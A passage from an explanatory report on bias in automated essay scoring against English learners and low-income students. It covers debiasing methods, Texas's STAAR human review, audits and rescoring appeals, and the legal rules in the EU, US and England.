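Results are less encouraging for models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of model on records from a mathematics platform with 118,971 students and from the Open University in Britain. All four predicted less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or similar support. Neither re-weighting nor adversarial training reduced the differences between groups in any run that preserved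 accuracy. At the highest λ, the second network did no better than chance at identifying a student's group, yet the models still predicted less accurately for the poorer students. Removing the recognizable traces of a group doesn't help if the model has less useful evidence about that group. Answer records are very different from essays, so this result is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the methods would fail in essay scoring.

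### Contrastive learning on matched essays

Contrastive learning changes how close essays are to each other in the model's representation. Fan and Yun built sets of three essays. The anchor might be a native speaker's essay with a score of 0.6. The positive is an English learner's essay within 0.02 of that score, and the negative is any essay whose score differs by more than 0.2. Half of the scheme starts from native speakers' essays and the other half from English learners'. Training then reduces this loss:

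loss = max(0, distance from anchor to positive − distance from anchor to negative + 1)

If the equally good essay is 1.5 away from the anchor and the much better or worse one is 1.2 away, the loss is 1.3. The loss reaches zero only when the much better or worse essay is at least 1 farther from the anchor than the equally good one is. After training on about 34,000 of these three-essay sets, Fan and Yun froze most of the network and trained a new final layer to produce scores.

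The contrastive model had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy of the methods compared, which suggests that a model can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. However, it got more training than the ordinary model, including eight extra passes for the final layer. Learning to separate good essays from bad ones could also raise QWK regardless of who wrote them. A comparison with an ordinary model trained for equally long would show how much of the improvement came from matching the groups.

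The larger problem is that the method relies on essays with equal scores being equally good. ASAP 2.0 raters scored source-based argumentative essays from 1 to 6, and a 6 requires "outstanding critical thinking". ELLIPSE raters scored English learners' command of the language from 1 to 5. The method could therefore match an ELLIPSE essay that has sophisticated sentences and a weak argument with a well-argued ASAP 2.0 essay, and training would push the model to treat them as equivalent.

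It is also unclear how Fan and Yun matched the two scales. ASAP 2.0 uses whole points, which convert to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. ELLIPSE scores individual language skills in half points, which convert to 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and so on. With those values, only the lowest and highest scores on the two scales are within 0.02 of each other, so tightening the limit to 0.01 would make no difference. But Fan and Yun report that it left fewer pairs and widened the gap from 0.062 to 0.068. They may have used finer scores, such as averages across raters or skills. Even then, a match would mean only that two essays are at about the same point on two different scales.

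The gap has the same problem, because all the native speakers' essays come from ASAP 2.0 and about two-thirds of the English learners' essays come from ELLIPSE. English learners in ASAP 2.0 rarely earn high scores (Ch'ng and Chua's test sample averaged 2.51 out of 6), so most of the high-scoring English learners in the comparison probably come from ELLIPSE. The figure of 0.103 may therefore largely reflect how the scorer's errors differ between the two tests. PERSUADE 2.0 would allow a cleaner experiment, since English learners and other students answered the same tasks and raters used the same six-point scale.

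Fan and Yun also examined 214 English learners' essays that the ordinary model had underrated and the contrastive model scored higher. These essays had longer sentences and more subordinate clauses than the average English learner's essay, and they conclude that the ordinary model had mistaken complex sentences for errors. But strong essays usually have longer sentences, and underrated essays tend to be strong ones, so they should have compared these essays with other English learners' essays that had the same human scores. The contrastive model also scored essays 0.03 too low overall, or about 0.15 of a point on a six-point scale.

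### Removing a group direction

Instead of retraining the whole model, a developer can edit the hidden state. Kwako and Ormerod suggested doing this to XLNet but didn't test it. The developer first trains a simple classifier to predict the group from the hidden state h. The classifier's weights form a list of numbers, w, which gives the direction in which the hidden state changes as the essay looks more typical of the group. The developer then subtracts the part of h that lies along that direction:

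h′ = h − (h·w)w ÷ |w|²

Here h·w means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |w|² is w·w. If the final layer computes the score as a·h + b, the edit changes the score by:

change in score = −(h·w)(a·w) ÷ |w|²

When a·w is zero, the scorer wasn't using the group direction at all, and removing it changes nothing.

If group and quality overlap, the edit can create a new bias. Take a hidden state with two numbers, one for how well the essay is organized and one for traces of a first language other than English. A fair scorer uses only organization, so a = (1, 0). English learners' essays are also less well organized on average in this example, so the classifier uses both numbers, with w = (−0.6, 0.8). After the edit, the score becomes:

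0.64 × organization + 0.48 × language traces

Before the edit, two essays with an organization value of 3 both scored 3. After it, the one with a language-trace value of 2 scores 2.88 and the one with no traces scores 1.92. The edit brought the groups' averages closer by rewarding traces of another language, and it made differences in organization count for 64% as much as before.

The developer can reduce this problem by training the classifier only on pairs of essays with the same human score, so that differences in quality can't help it identify the group. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on science answers that could usually recognize English learners even in such pairs, so there may be a real direction to remove. In a writing test, though, part of that direction would reflect command of English, which the test is supposed to measure.

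Huang and colleagues found a similar overlap among scoring criteria. Pushing their models' internal activity toward better grammar, vocabulary, cohesion or spelling raised the score. When they removed the component these directions shared, the same pushes slightly lowered the score. Nearly all the models' usable information about quality was in the shared component, so removing a group direction that overlapped with it would also remove information needed for scoring.

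Projection would probably have done little for XLNet, because its hidden state contained little group information to subtract on the two tasks where its gaps for English learners were largest.

### Recalibrating everyone's scores

Changing the scores after the model has produced them requires no access to its internal workings, so it also works for commercial systems. The usual recalibration gives machine scores the same average and spread as human scores:

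final score = human average + (human spread ÷ machine spread) × (machine score − machine average)

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Llama 3.1 70B, an open Meta model from 2024, scored ASAP 2.0 essays an average of 0.39 points lower than the raters did when the instructions named only the scale. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 1.01 for the raters. Recalibrating its scores to match the raters' mean and standard deviation would remove the 0.39-point gap and multiply every difference between essays by 1.4 (1.01 ÷ 0.72). A strong essay that had scored too low because of the model's narrower range would regain some points, but any penalty for non-native phrasing would also become 1.4 times as large.

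Recalibration gives the same new score to any two essays that had the same machine score, so it can't correct a bias between them. It could add back the 0.03 that the contrastive model took off everyone's scores, as Fan and Yun recommend, but the gap between native speakers and English learners would remain.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends estimating these corrections from small samples of human-scored essays. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect that a model scored too low, because the models were often about a full point too harsh. Estimating the size of the correction precisely takes many more essays. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, the margin of error is about 0.6 points with five essays and 0.1 with 200. A developer also needs to check each group separately, since a correction estimated mainly from native speakers'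 essays could leave a large penalty on English learners.

### Should the correction depend on the group?

The most direct way to fix a gap is to correct each group's scores separately. If an audit shows that a scorer gives English learners 0.2 points too little, the developer adds 0.2 to each of their scores. An English learner's essay with a machine score of 3.4 would then get 3.6, which rounds to 4, while an identical essay by a student outside that group would stay at 3.4, which rounds to 3.

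The case for correcting a group's scores is strongest when new scores from careful human raters have confirmed that the automated scorer penalizes the group. If the developer reported the raw scores, it would knowingly give the group less than it earned, possibly for the months it takes to build a better scorer. The correction is also easy to inspect, unlike a change spread across millions of model weights, and the developer can withdraw it as soon as the scorer improves.

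The case against adding points by label is that it helps the wrong people. A scorer that takes in only the text gives identical essays identical scores, so if it underrates English learners, it does so by undervaluing something in their writing. A student who lost the English learner label last month but still writes "many student is" gets nothing, while a fluent student whose school hasn't yet removed the label gets 0.2 points. An economic label is even less precise. Adding the same amount to everyone with the label also does little for the group's strongest writers, who may have lost much more than the average, and it raises the scores of weak writers whom the scorer may already be overrating.

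The correction may also be too large, because part of the measured gap may come from rater error. On a test where students compete on one scale, these objections outweigh the benefits. A state that reports only average scores for each group could correct those averages and leave individual students' scores alone, which avoids giving identical essays different scores.

Developers can also give the model the group labels and let it learn its own adjustment. Ch'ng and Chua placed each student's gender, race or ethnicity, income label, disability status and English learner status before the essay, and QWK fell from 0.727 to 0.656. With the labels, the scorer overrated English learners by 0.31 points and other students by 0.24, compared with 0.14 and 0.11 without them. Economically disadvantaged students and other students had similar average errors without the labels but not with them.

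The design of the test may partly explain the drop in accuracy. The training settings were tuned for the text-only version, and about 16% of the essays had no income label, so the model was given "Unknown" instead. Adding accurate information shouldn't have to make a model this much worse, so another design might lose less accuracy. The objection about identical essays would still apply.

### ETS's penalized prediction

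ETS researchers have worked on a compromise that uses group labels to build the scoring formula but not to score anyone. Best linear prediction finds the weights that best predict a student's true score from human scores and other evidence, such as e-rater's features. If this treats demographic groups differently, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, propose adding a penalty. In simplified form, the weights minimize:

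average squared error + λ × the sum, over groups, of group share × (group's average error)²

If a formula scores a group with 25% of the students 0.15 too low and everyone else 0.05 too high, the weighted sum of the squared group errors is 0.25 × 0.15² + 0.75 × 0.05², or 0.0075. With λ at 10, the penalty is 0.075, so the method would choose weights that removed both group errors as long as they raised the average squared error by less than that. The same formula applies to everyone, so identical evidence leads to identical scores. *Application of Best Linear Prediction and Penalized Best Linear Prediction* (Haberman, 2020) describes using both methods on ETS tests, including the TOEFL iBT and the GRE.

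The penalty can reduce fairness between equally good writers as well as accuracy. It pushes each group's average machine score toward the group's average human score. Because the formula can't use group labels, it may do this by giving more weight to features that differ between the groups, such as length or phrasing typical of a first language. The groups' averages would then match the raters' averages, but an English learner and a native speaker who wrote equally good essays could get scores that are further apart than before. An auditor should therefore check the conditional score difference before and after adding the penalty, because the penalty controls only overall differences.

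### Rewording the rubric for a prompted scorer

For prompted scorers, changing the instructions costs almost nothing, but its effects are hard to predict. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compared short instructions, which named only the criteria and the scale, with instructions that included the full rubric. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric improved the single overall score on ASAP 2.0 but worsened the six separate scores on ELLIPSE:

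| Collection | Instructions | QWK | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Short | 0.533 | −0.39 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Full rubric | 0.601 | −0.05 |
| ELLIPSE | Short | 0.321 | −0.66 |
| ELLIPSE | Full rubric | 0.235 | −0.83 |

With short instructions, the model scored the ELLIPSE essays 1.04 points too low on grammar and 1.05 on conventions, but only 0.12 on cohesion. All the ELLIPSE writers are English learners, so the study can't show whether the model would score native speakers with the same errors as low. But a school that improved its instructions using essays from the general population could make English learners' scores worse without noticing.

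Telling the model to ignore language errors isn't a reliable fix either, as the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues showed. They didn't test the model without that instruction, though, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction helped a little or had no effect.

Another idea is to ask for separate scores for ideas and language and use only the ideas score, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the ideas score might still depend on spelling. In their 25 models, pushing the internal activity toward better spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect on scores, whichever criterion the researchers had degraded in the essay. Pushing it toward more relevant arguments had no detectable effect. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a current commercial model could separate the criteria better. A school can check by correcting the grammar in a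 sample of essays, without changing the arguments, and seeing whether the ideas scores rise.

Some developers use software to find the rubric wording that produces the closest match to human scores. *RubricWorld* (2026), which describes one such method, warns that the human scores may themselves contain bias and that average results can hide unequal errors across groups. An automatic search would favor wording that reproduced a harsh rater's habits if doing so raised agreement with the human scores.

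Fine-tuning can make a scorer less sensitive to the wording of its instructions. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested language models as graders of university computer science exams, and some of the instructions told the models to grade harshly. After light fine-tuning on about 3,900 graded examples, five small open models agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human did, and the harsh instructions had little effect. But the fine-tuned models would inherit any bias in the grades they were trained on.

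### Choosing examples and withholding background

Example essays show a model what a score means more concretely than a rubric can. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a study that used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to score essays from 0 to 10. For each criterion, the instructions contained two example essays with suggested scores and reasons. Human graders had trained on the same examples, so they and the model had a common standard.

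Two examples can also mislead the model. If the stronger one is long and polished, the examples don't show whether the argument or the polish earned the high score. A developer can separate the two by including a well-argued essay with an English learner's grammar errors, a short essay that earned a high score, and a fluent essay with little content. The Hechinger Report suggested, without test results, that sample essays or reworded instructions might reduce the penalty ETS researchers found for Asian American students. To test this, a developer can score the same essays with and without the added examples and compare both sets of scores with new human scores for each group.

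The instructions should leave out the student's background. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four language models for feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE. They then repeated the request for the same essays with one added sentence about the student, such as a statement that the student was designated an English language learner. For students described as English learners, the models used words like "spelling", "verb" and "tense" more often, and words like "evidence", "claim" and "counterargument" less often. Feedback for students described as Hispanic also emphasized English corrections, although the instructions didn't mention their language ability.

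Tan and colleagues measured the change with lists of the 20 words that best distinguished each kind of feedback. Stating that a student was an English learner raised the share of feedback words on the English-learner list from 4.9% to 8.7%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them, so the shift in topics is better evidence than the percentage. They studied feedback, not scores, and the newest of the four models dates from 2024. But a student who gets advice about tenses instead of using evidence loses a chance to improve the argument, which could affect later scores.

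Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Removing names, school names and group labels is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but it can't remove signs of a student's background from the writing itself.

Giving the model some background may help. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* suggests that a model with no information about the learner may judge the essay against an idealized native speaker, which could explain its harsh scores on ELLIPSE. A developer can address this by describing the test and its rubric, for example by stating that all the writers are English learners in grades 8 to 12. Because every essay comes with the same description, no student's score depends on a personal label.

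### Averaging several runs

A prompted scorer may give the same essay a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the bias:

expected squared error = bias² + variance between runs ÷ number of runs

If a model scores English learners 0.3 points too low and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging five runs reduces the expected squared error from 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. More runs cannot reduce it below 0.09, because every run contains the same 0.3-point penalty. If the developer has set the model to always give the most likely answer, repeated runs will be nearly identical and averaging them will barely reduce the error.

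Averaging scores over different wordings of the instructions, or over different models, can cancel some of the errors they don't share. But LLaMA and Qwen both marked down non-native phrasing in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, so their average would too. Averaging also improves agreement with human raters, which could lead a school to believe it had fixed a bias that hadn't changed.

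## Human review, appeals and legal duties

A testing program that can't remove all the bias from an automated scorer can still limit the harm. People can score the essays the machine is most likely to get wrong, check a random sample of the others, and rescore an essay when a school disputes the result. Texas has used all of these safeguards since December 2023, when its automated engine began scoring written answers on the state's STAAR tests.

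### Which essays people should score

The engine scores every answer, and a set of rules decides which answers people score as well. In spring 2024 the Texas Education Agency applied the rules in this order:

1. Some answers get a 0 automatically, and nobody reads them. For essays, these are blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers of eight words or fewer, the same text repeated, text copied mostly from the test, and answers written mainly in Spanish.
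2. About 10% of the remaining answers, chosen at random, go to human raters.
3. Unusual answers go to expert raters. Examples are answers full of words that the engine didn't meet in training, and very short essays that it scored above the minimum.
4. Answers on which the engine has low confidence go to human raters.

When a person scores an essay, that score replaces the engine's, and people supplied 28.2% of the final scores that spring. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* describes a simpler arrangement, in which people score the essays that the state's engine can't handle and check a percentage of the rest.

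Texas uses a separate model to estimate, from the pattern of the engine's outputs, the probability that the engine's score matches the final human score. The state sends the tenth of essays with the lowest probabilities to human scorers. Because the agency refitted the engine during the season and both versions flagged essays, the rule selected 16.5% of essays rather than 10%.

Human raters also agree less often on low-confidence essays. Two raters gave the same rubric score about 55% of the time, compared with 67% in the random sample. The engine's two models matched the raters on 52% and 55% of the low-confidence ratings, almost as often as the raters matched each other, so a human score on such an essay is not necessarily right. Texas has two people score each essay sent for human review and adds their scores together. If the scores differ by more than a point, an expert decides.

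Low confidence is also a poor detector of bias. The confidence model learns from agreement with human raters, so it can't flag an essay that the raters and the engine would both underrate. It may also miss cases where the engine consistently scores one kind of writing too low. Suppose an engine underrates 600 of 10,000 essays by English learners. Sending a random 17% of the essays to human review would catch about 100 of the 600, so confidence routing helps these students only if it catches many more than that. A developer can check this by measuring what share of the underrated essays in the random sample the confidence model had flagged.

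The Texas rules do not account for how close a student is to passing, although this often determines whether an error matters. Texas adds two ratings to give each essay up to six points for ideas. In the random sample, the engine's ideas score matched the human score on 54% of essays, differed by one point on 36% and differed by more on 10%. If the engine scores below the human as often as above, a human rereading would add at least a point for about 23% of the students who are one point short of the next performance level.

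Texas now rescores some of these essays without a request. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Texas Tribune, the state rescored essays free of charge when a student was one point below the next level. Rereading only the near misses corrects the scores of students who were wrongly failed but not those who were wrongly passed, so it raises the passing rate. This is reasonable for a graduation test, where a wrong failure does more damage than a wrong pass. If the aim is accurate averages for schools or student groups, people should reread essays on both sides of the cutoff.

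The automatic zeros deserve more scrutiny than they get. About 10% of all essays received one in spring 2024, and almost 16% did in grade 3. Most were for answers of eight words or fewer (4.7% of essays) or copied text (3.9%). Only about 0.1%, or roughly 3,000 essays, were mainly in Spanish. Human raters would probably have given most of these essays a 0 too, since their rules also reject answers that aren't in the tested language. But an English learner who relies heavily on the passage's wording could be given a zero under the copying rule, which applies when 80% of an essay matches the test material. Texas draws its random sample after assigning the automatic zeros, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often the rule is wrong. The state could estimate this by adding a few hundred of the zeros to the raters' normal work.

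### Keeping the audit running

Of the essays routed to human raters, only the random sample can show how the engine scores typical students, because the flagged essays are unusual by definition. The raters must not see the engine's score, or they may move their own scores toward it, and Texas withholds it from them.

Texas is large enough that a 10% sample includes thousands of essays by English learners on every task. A smaller program has to choose its sample more carefully. Suppose it has 20,000 essays on a task, including 3,000 by English learners, and can afford 2,000 human readings. A simple random sample would contain about 300 English learners' essays. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, the audit could reliably detect a difference between the groups of about 0.11 standard deviations. With 600 essays by English learners and 1,400 by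 other students, it could detect a difference of about 0.08 for the same money. To estimate accuracy for the whole test, the auditor would then count each English learner's essay as 5 essays and each of the others as about 12.

The Texas sample gives some reassurance about averages. The agency subtracts machine scores from human scores, so its signs are the reverse of the usual ones. After switching them, the average differences on essays were:

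| Student group | Ideas | Language conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent bilingual | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Economically disadvantaged | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| White | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The engine scored emergent bilingual students slightly higher than the raters did, and the differences between groups were tiny. But averages can hide errors at the top and bottom of the scale. About 17% of the essays in the sample were also used to refit or check the engine, which may make its results look slightly better than they are.

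The agency applied a limit of 0.15 to every group, whereas the ETS framework sets a limit of 0.10 for groups. On one third-grade reading question, the engine scored emergent bilingual students 0.13 higher than the raters did and White students 0.15 higher. The 0.10 limit would have flagged that question because the engine was too lenient with all groups.

An audit covers one scorer on one set of questions, so the program has to repeat it when either changes. A new essay task needs its own audit because bias can differ widely between tasks, as XLNet's gaps for English learners did. The program also has to repeat the audit when the student population changes, because an engine that works well for a district's Spanish speakers may not work for recently arrived Arabic speakers. If the newcomers were few, the average for all English learners would barely change.

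A new version of the model is the easiest change to miss, especially if the scorer runs on a company's general language model. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, cite evidence that such models' scoring can shift with updates. A program can catch these shifts by rescoring a fixed set of essays with each version. If two versions' scores for the same essay typically differ by 0.4 of a point, about 250 essays per group are enough to detect that the update moved one group's average score 0.1 of a point more than another's. This test needs no new human scores, but the program needs them to learn which version is more accurate.

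Texas refits its scoring engine every season. During the 2024 test, the state received four reports a day on how many answers had gone to human scorers and how closely the engine's scores matched theirs. Those reports can reveal a sudden fault, but finding bias requires breaking the results down by student group.

### What to publish by group

Outsiders can check a program's claim of fairness only if it publishes results by student group. The 2024 Texas report goes some of the way:

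| Results for each group | In the Texas report? |
|---|---|
| Number of essays in the random sample | Yes |
| Machine and human scores compared, for each question | Yes |
| Machine scores of students with the same human score | No |
| Students who are both English learners and economically disadvantaged | No |
| Share of essays that got an automatic 0 | No, only totals by grade |
| Share that went to people for low confidence or unusual text | No, only totals by grade |

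The routing shares matter because they show which students get a human reader. If people score 40% of English learners' essays and 25% of other students', the two groups are in effect scored by different methods. This may help or hurt the English learners, depending on whether the raters are fairer than the engine. A program should also publish how many rescoring requests each group made and how many of those raised a score.

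### The dispute over the Texas engine

Texas redesigned STAAR after a new law required at least 25% of its questions to be open-ended, and the test now has six to seven times as many open-ended questions as before. The Texas Tribune reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. A spokesperson for the state education agency told the newspaper in 2026 that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results.

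If the estimate covers only the reading tests, the extra cost works out to $2 to $3 for each of the roughly 7 million reading answers scored by machine in 2024. At that rate, having a person read every essay that got a 0 for copying would cost around $300,000. The state could do this without scoring everything by hand.

Texas AFT, a teachers' union, objected that the state had introduced the engine quietly and raised concerns about transparency and bias. Rocio Raña, whose company uses automated scoring in its own tests for bilingual students, told Tamez-Robledo (2024), in *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?*, that such a system should take two to five years to develop and should reach schools gradually. Raña also said developers tend to train these systems on writing by white, middle-class people who speak only English.

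That last point applies only partly to Texas, because the agency refits the engine on answers from its own students, many of whom are emergent bilingual. The case for a slower introduction is stronger, because the agency published its group results for spring 2024 after the engine had scored the test.

Tamez-Robledo raised the possibility of the state sending answers that contain Spanish to human scorers, and Raña replied that scoring bilingual children's essays differently would be discrimination. The 2024 rules gave a 0 to essays written mainly in Spanish, while human scorers grade every written answer on the separate Spanish version of STAAR. Choosing essays for human scoring by how they are written, under rules that apply to everyone, avoids some of Raña's objection, but choosing them by a student's label would have the same weakness as adding points by label.

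Critics also pointed to a jump in zeros on written answers in December 2023. The agency said this was because many of the students were retaking the test, and a new rubric also allowed a 0 for weak content. Spring 2024 results suggest the engine wasn't unusually harsh once an essay got past the automatic rules. In the random sample, it gave fewer zeros for ideas than the human raters in all eight grades (38% against 47% in grade 5, for example).

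### What rescoring requests can't show

Schools can ask Texas to have a person rescore a written answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. The computer had originally assigned 58% of these, and people the rest.

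The computer's larger share of raised scores doesn't show that it makes more mistakes, because it also assigns far more scores. If the shares were about the same as in 2024, people scored 28% of the answers and accounted for 42% of the raised scores, so a human-scored answer was nearly twice as likely as a machine-scored one to have its score raised. This difference doesn't show that people are worse scorers, because the routing rules give them the hardest answers.

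The success rate of requests isn't informative on its own. About 21% of the 2026 requests led to a higher score, but if schools had picked essays at random, ordinary disagreement between the engine and the raters would have raised the ideas score by at least a point in roughly the same share of cases. Appeals also succeed often when people do the scoring. Karjus and colleagues report that in Estonia's national school-leaving exam, where two people score each essay, 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024 raised the score.

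None of this measures bias, because schools choose which answers to dispute. They have good reason to pick students just below a performance level, since STAAR results count toward the A-to-F ratings of schools and districts, and years of failing grades can lead to a state takeover. They have little reason to request a rescore for an underrated student in the middle of a level. The figures Menchaca reports don't break down requests or raised scores by English learner status or income. Even if they did, each group's success rate would reflect which answers schools had disputed and why. The random sample avoids this problem because no one chooses the essays.

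### Who gets to appeal

Appeals can create unfairness between groups even when the scoring engine underrates each group's essays equally often. Suppose two districts each submit 1,000 essays, and the engine underrates 100 in each. One district disputes 60 of its underrated essays and the other disputes 10, and every dispute succeeds. That leaves 40 essays in the first district and 90 in the second with scores that are too low.

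In Texas, access to rescoring depends on the district. According to the Texas Education Agency, a parent who doubts a score has to go through district testing staff, who file the request. Bot Mutiny reports a fee of $50 per test, charged only if the score doesn't change. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests and 34% of them received higher scores, so it would have paid up to about $170,000. That is nearly $100 for each raised score, compared with a statewide average of around $190. A district with a small budget, or without staff who can reread essays and judge which ones are worth disputing, will probably request rescoring less often.

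More than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks made requests in 2026. Some others considered it and declined, including North East ISD in San Antonio, which decided after a review that requests wouldn't help its students' scores or its ratings. But Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that requests had previously been rare and attributed the rise to superintendents and the media spreading the word. Districts that hadn't heard about the requests wouldn't have made any, whatever their students' scores.

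A review that covers everyone avoids this problem. *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), a Texas Tribune report carried by The Gilmer Mirror, describes a separate check in which the state reviewed more than 1.6 million exams without waiting for requests. About 27,200 students gained credit. The scoring engine had never handled the answers, which were short typed responses, so the result doesn't show how well the engine scores. The agency gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" where the answer was "first".

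Texas could bring its appeals closer to that model by extending the free automatic rescoring to students two points below a level, letting parents file directly, and waiving the fee for economically disadvantaged students. The first change would help most, because it doesn't require anyone to know that appeals exist.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. According to Karjus and colleagues, this brings strict requirements for risk management, data governance, transparency, documentation and human oversight. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article sets no numerical limit, so a provider still has to decide whether a gap of 0.10 standard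 deviations is acceptable and defend that decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on grounds that include language, social origin and property, which covers both of the groups most at risk in essay scoring.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so an exam board should check the amended text for the date that applies.

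Karjus and colleagues conclude that high-stakes exams can't rely on fully automated grading and that teachers or trained assessors must keep responsibility for final scores. The Act requires that people be able to oversee and override a system, which is not quite the same as having a person score each essay. It is debatable whether a design like Texas's, in which nobody reads most of the answers, would provide enough oversight.

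American rules are more scattered. Under the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, test makers should collect evidence that scores on written answers are valid for the relevant subgroups and document the basis for any scoring algorithm. A 2023 report by the US Office of Educational Technology recommends that educators keep authority over decisions and be able to inspect and override AI systems. The *Standards* are professional guidance, and neither document is legally binding.

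The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools, gives the professional standards some legal force. It requires state tests to be valid, reliable and consistent with recognized professional standards, and outside experts review each state's evidence, including evidence on scoring procedures and fairness to student groups. States must also report results separately for English learners and economically disadvantaged students. Those reports show score gaps but don't show whether biased scoring contributes to them. The law doesn't set a maximum difference between machine and human scores for any student group.

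Civil-rights law protects students who are learning English more than it protects low-income students. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin, but not by poverty, in programs that receive federal money. The Supreme Court applied it to students who didn't speak English in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). Unintentional bias is also hard to challenge. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over practices that merely have unequal effects, and a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to make such cases a low priority. In 2000 a federal judge accepted that Black and Hispanic students had failed Texas's graduation test at much higher rates, but upheld the test because the state had shown an educational need for it.

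England is stricter about who does the scoring. Its exam regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of students' work doesn't comply with its rules, which call for human judgment. It cited bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency among its concerns, but left room for AI in supporting roles such as checking human marking. Exam boards must also look for features of their qualifications that could disadvantage students who share a characteristic protected by equality law. Those characteristics include race and national origin but not family income, so an exam board could meet that duty without checking whether its scoring disadvantages poorer students.
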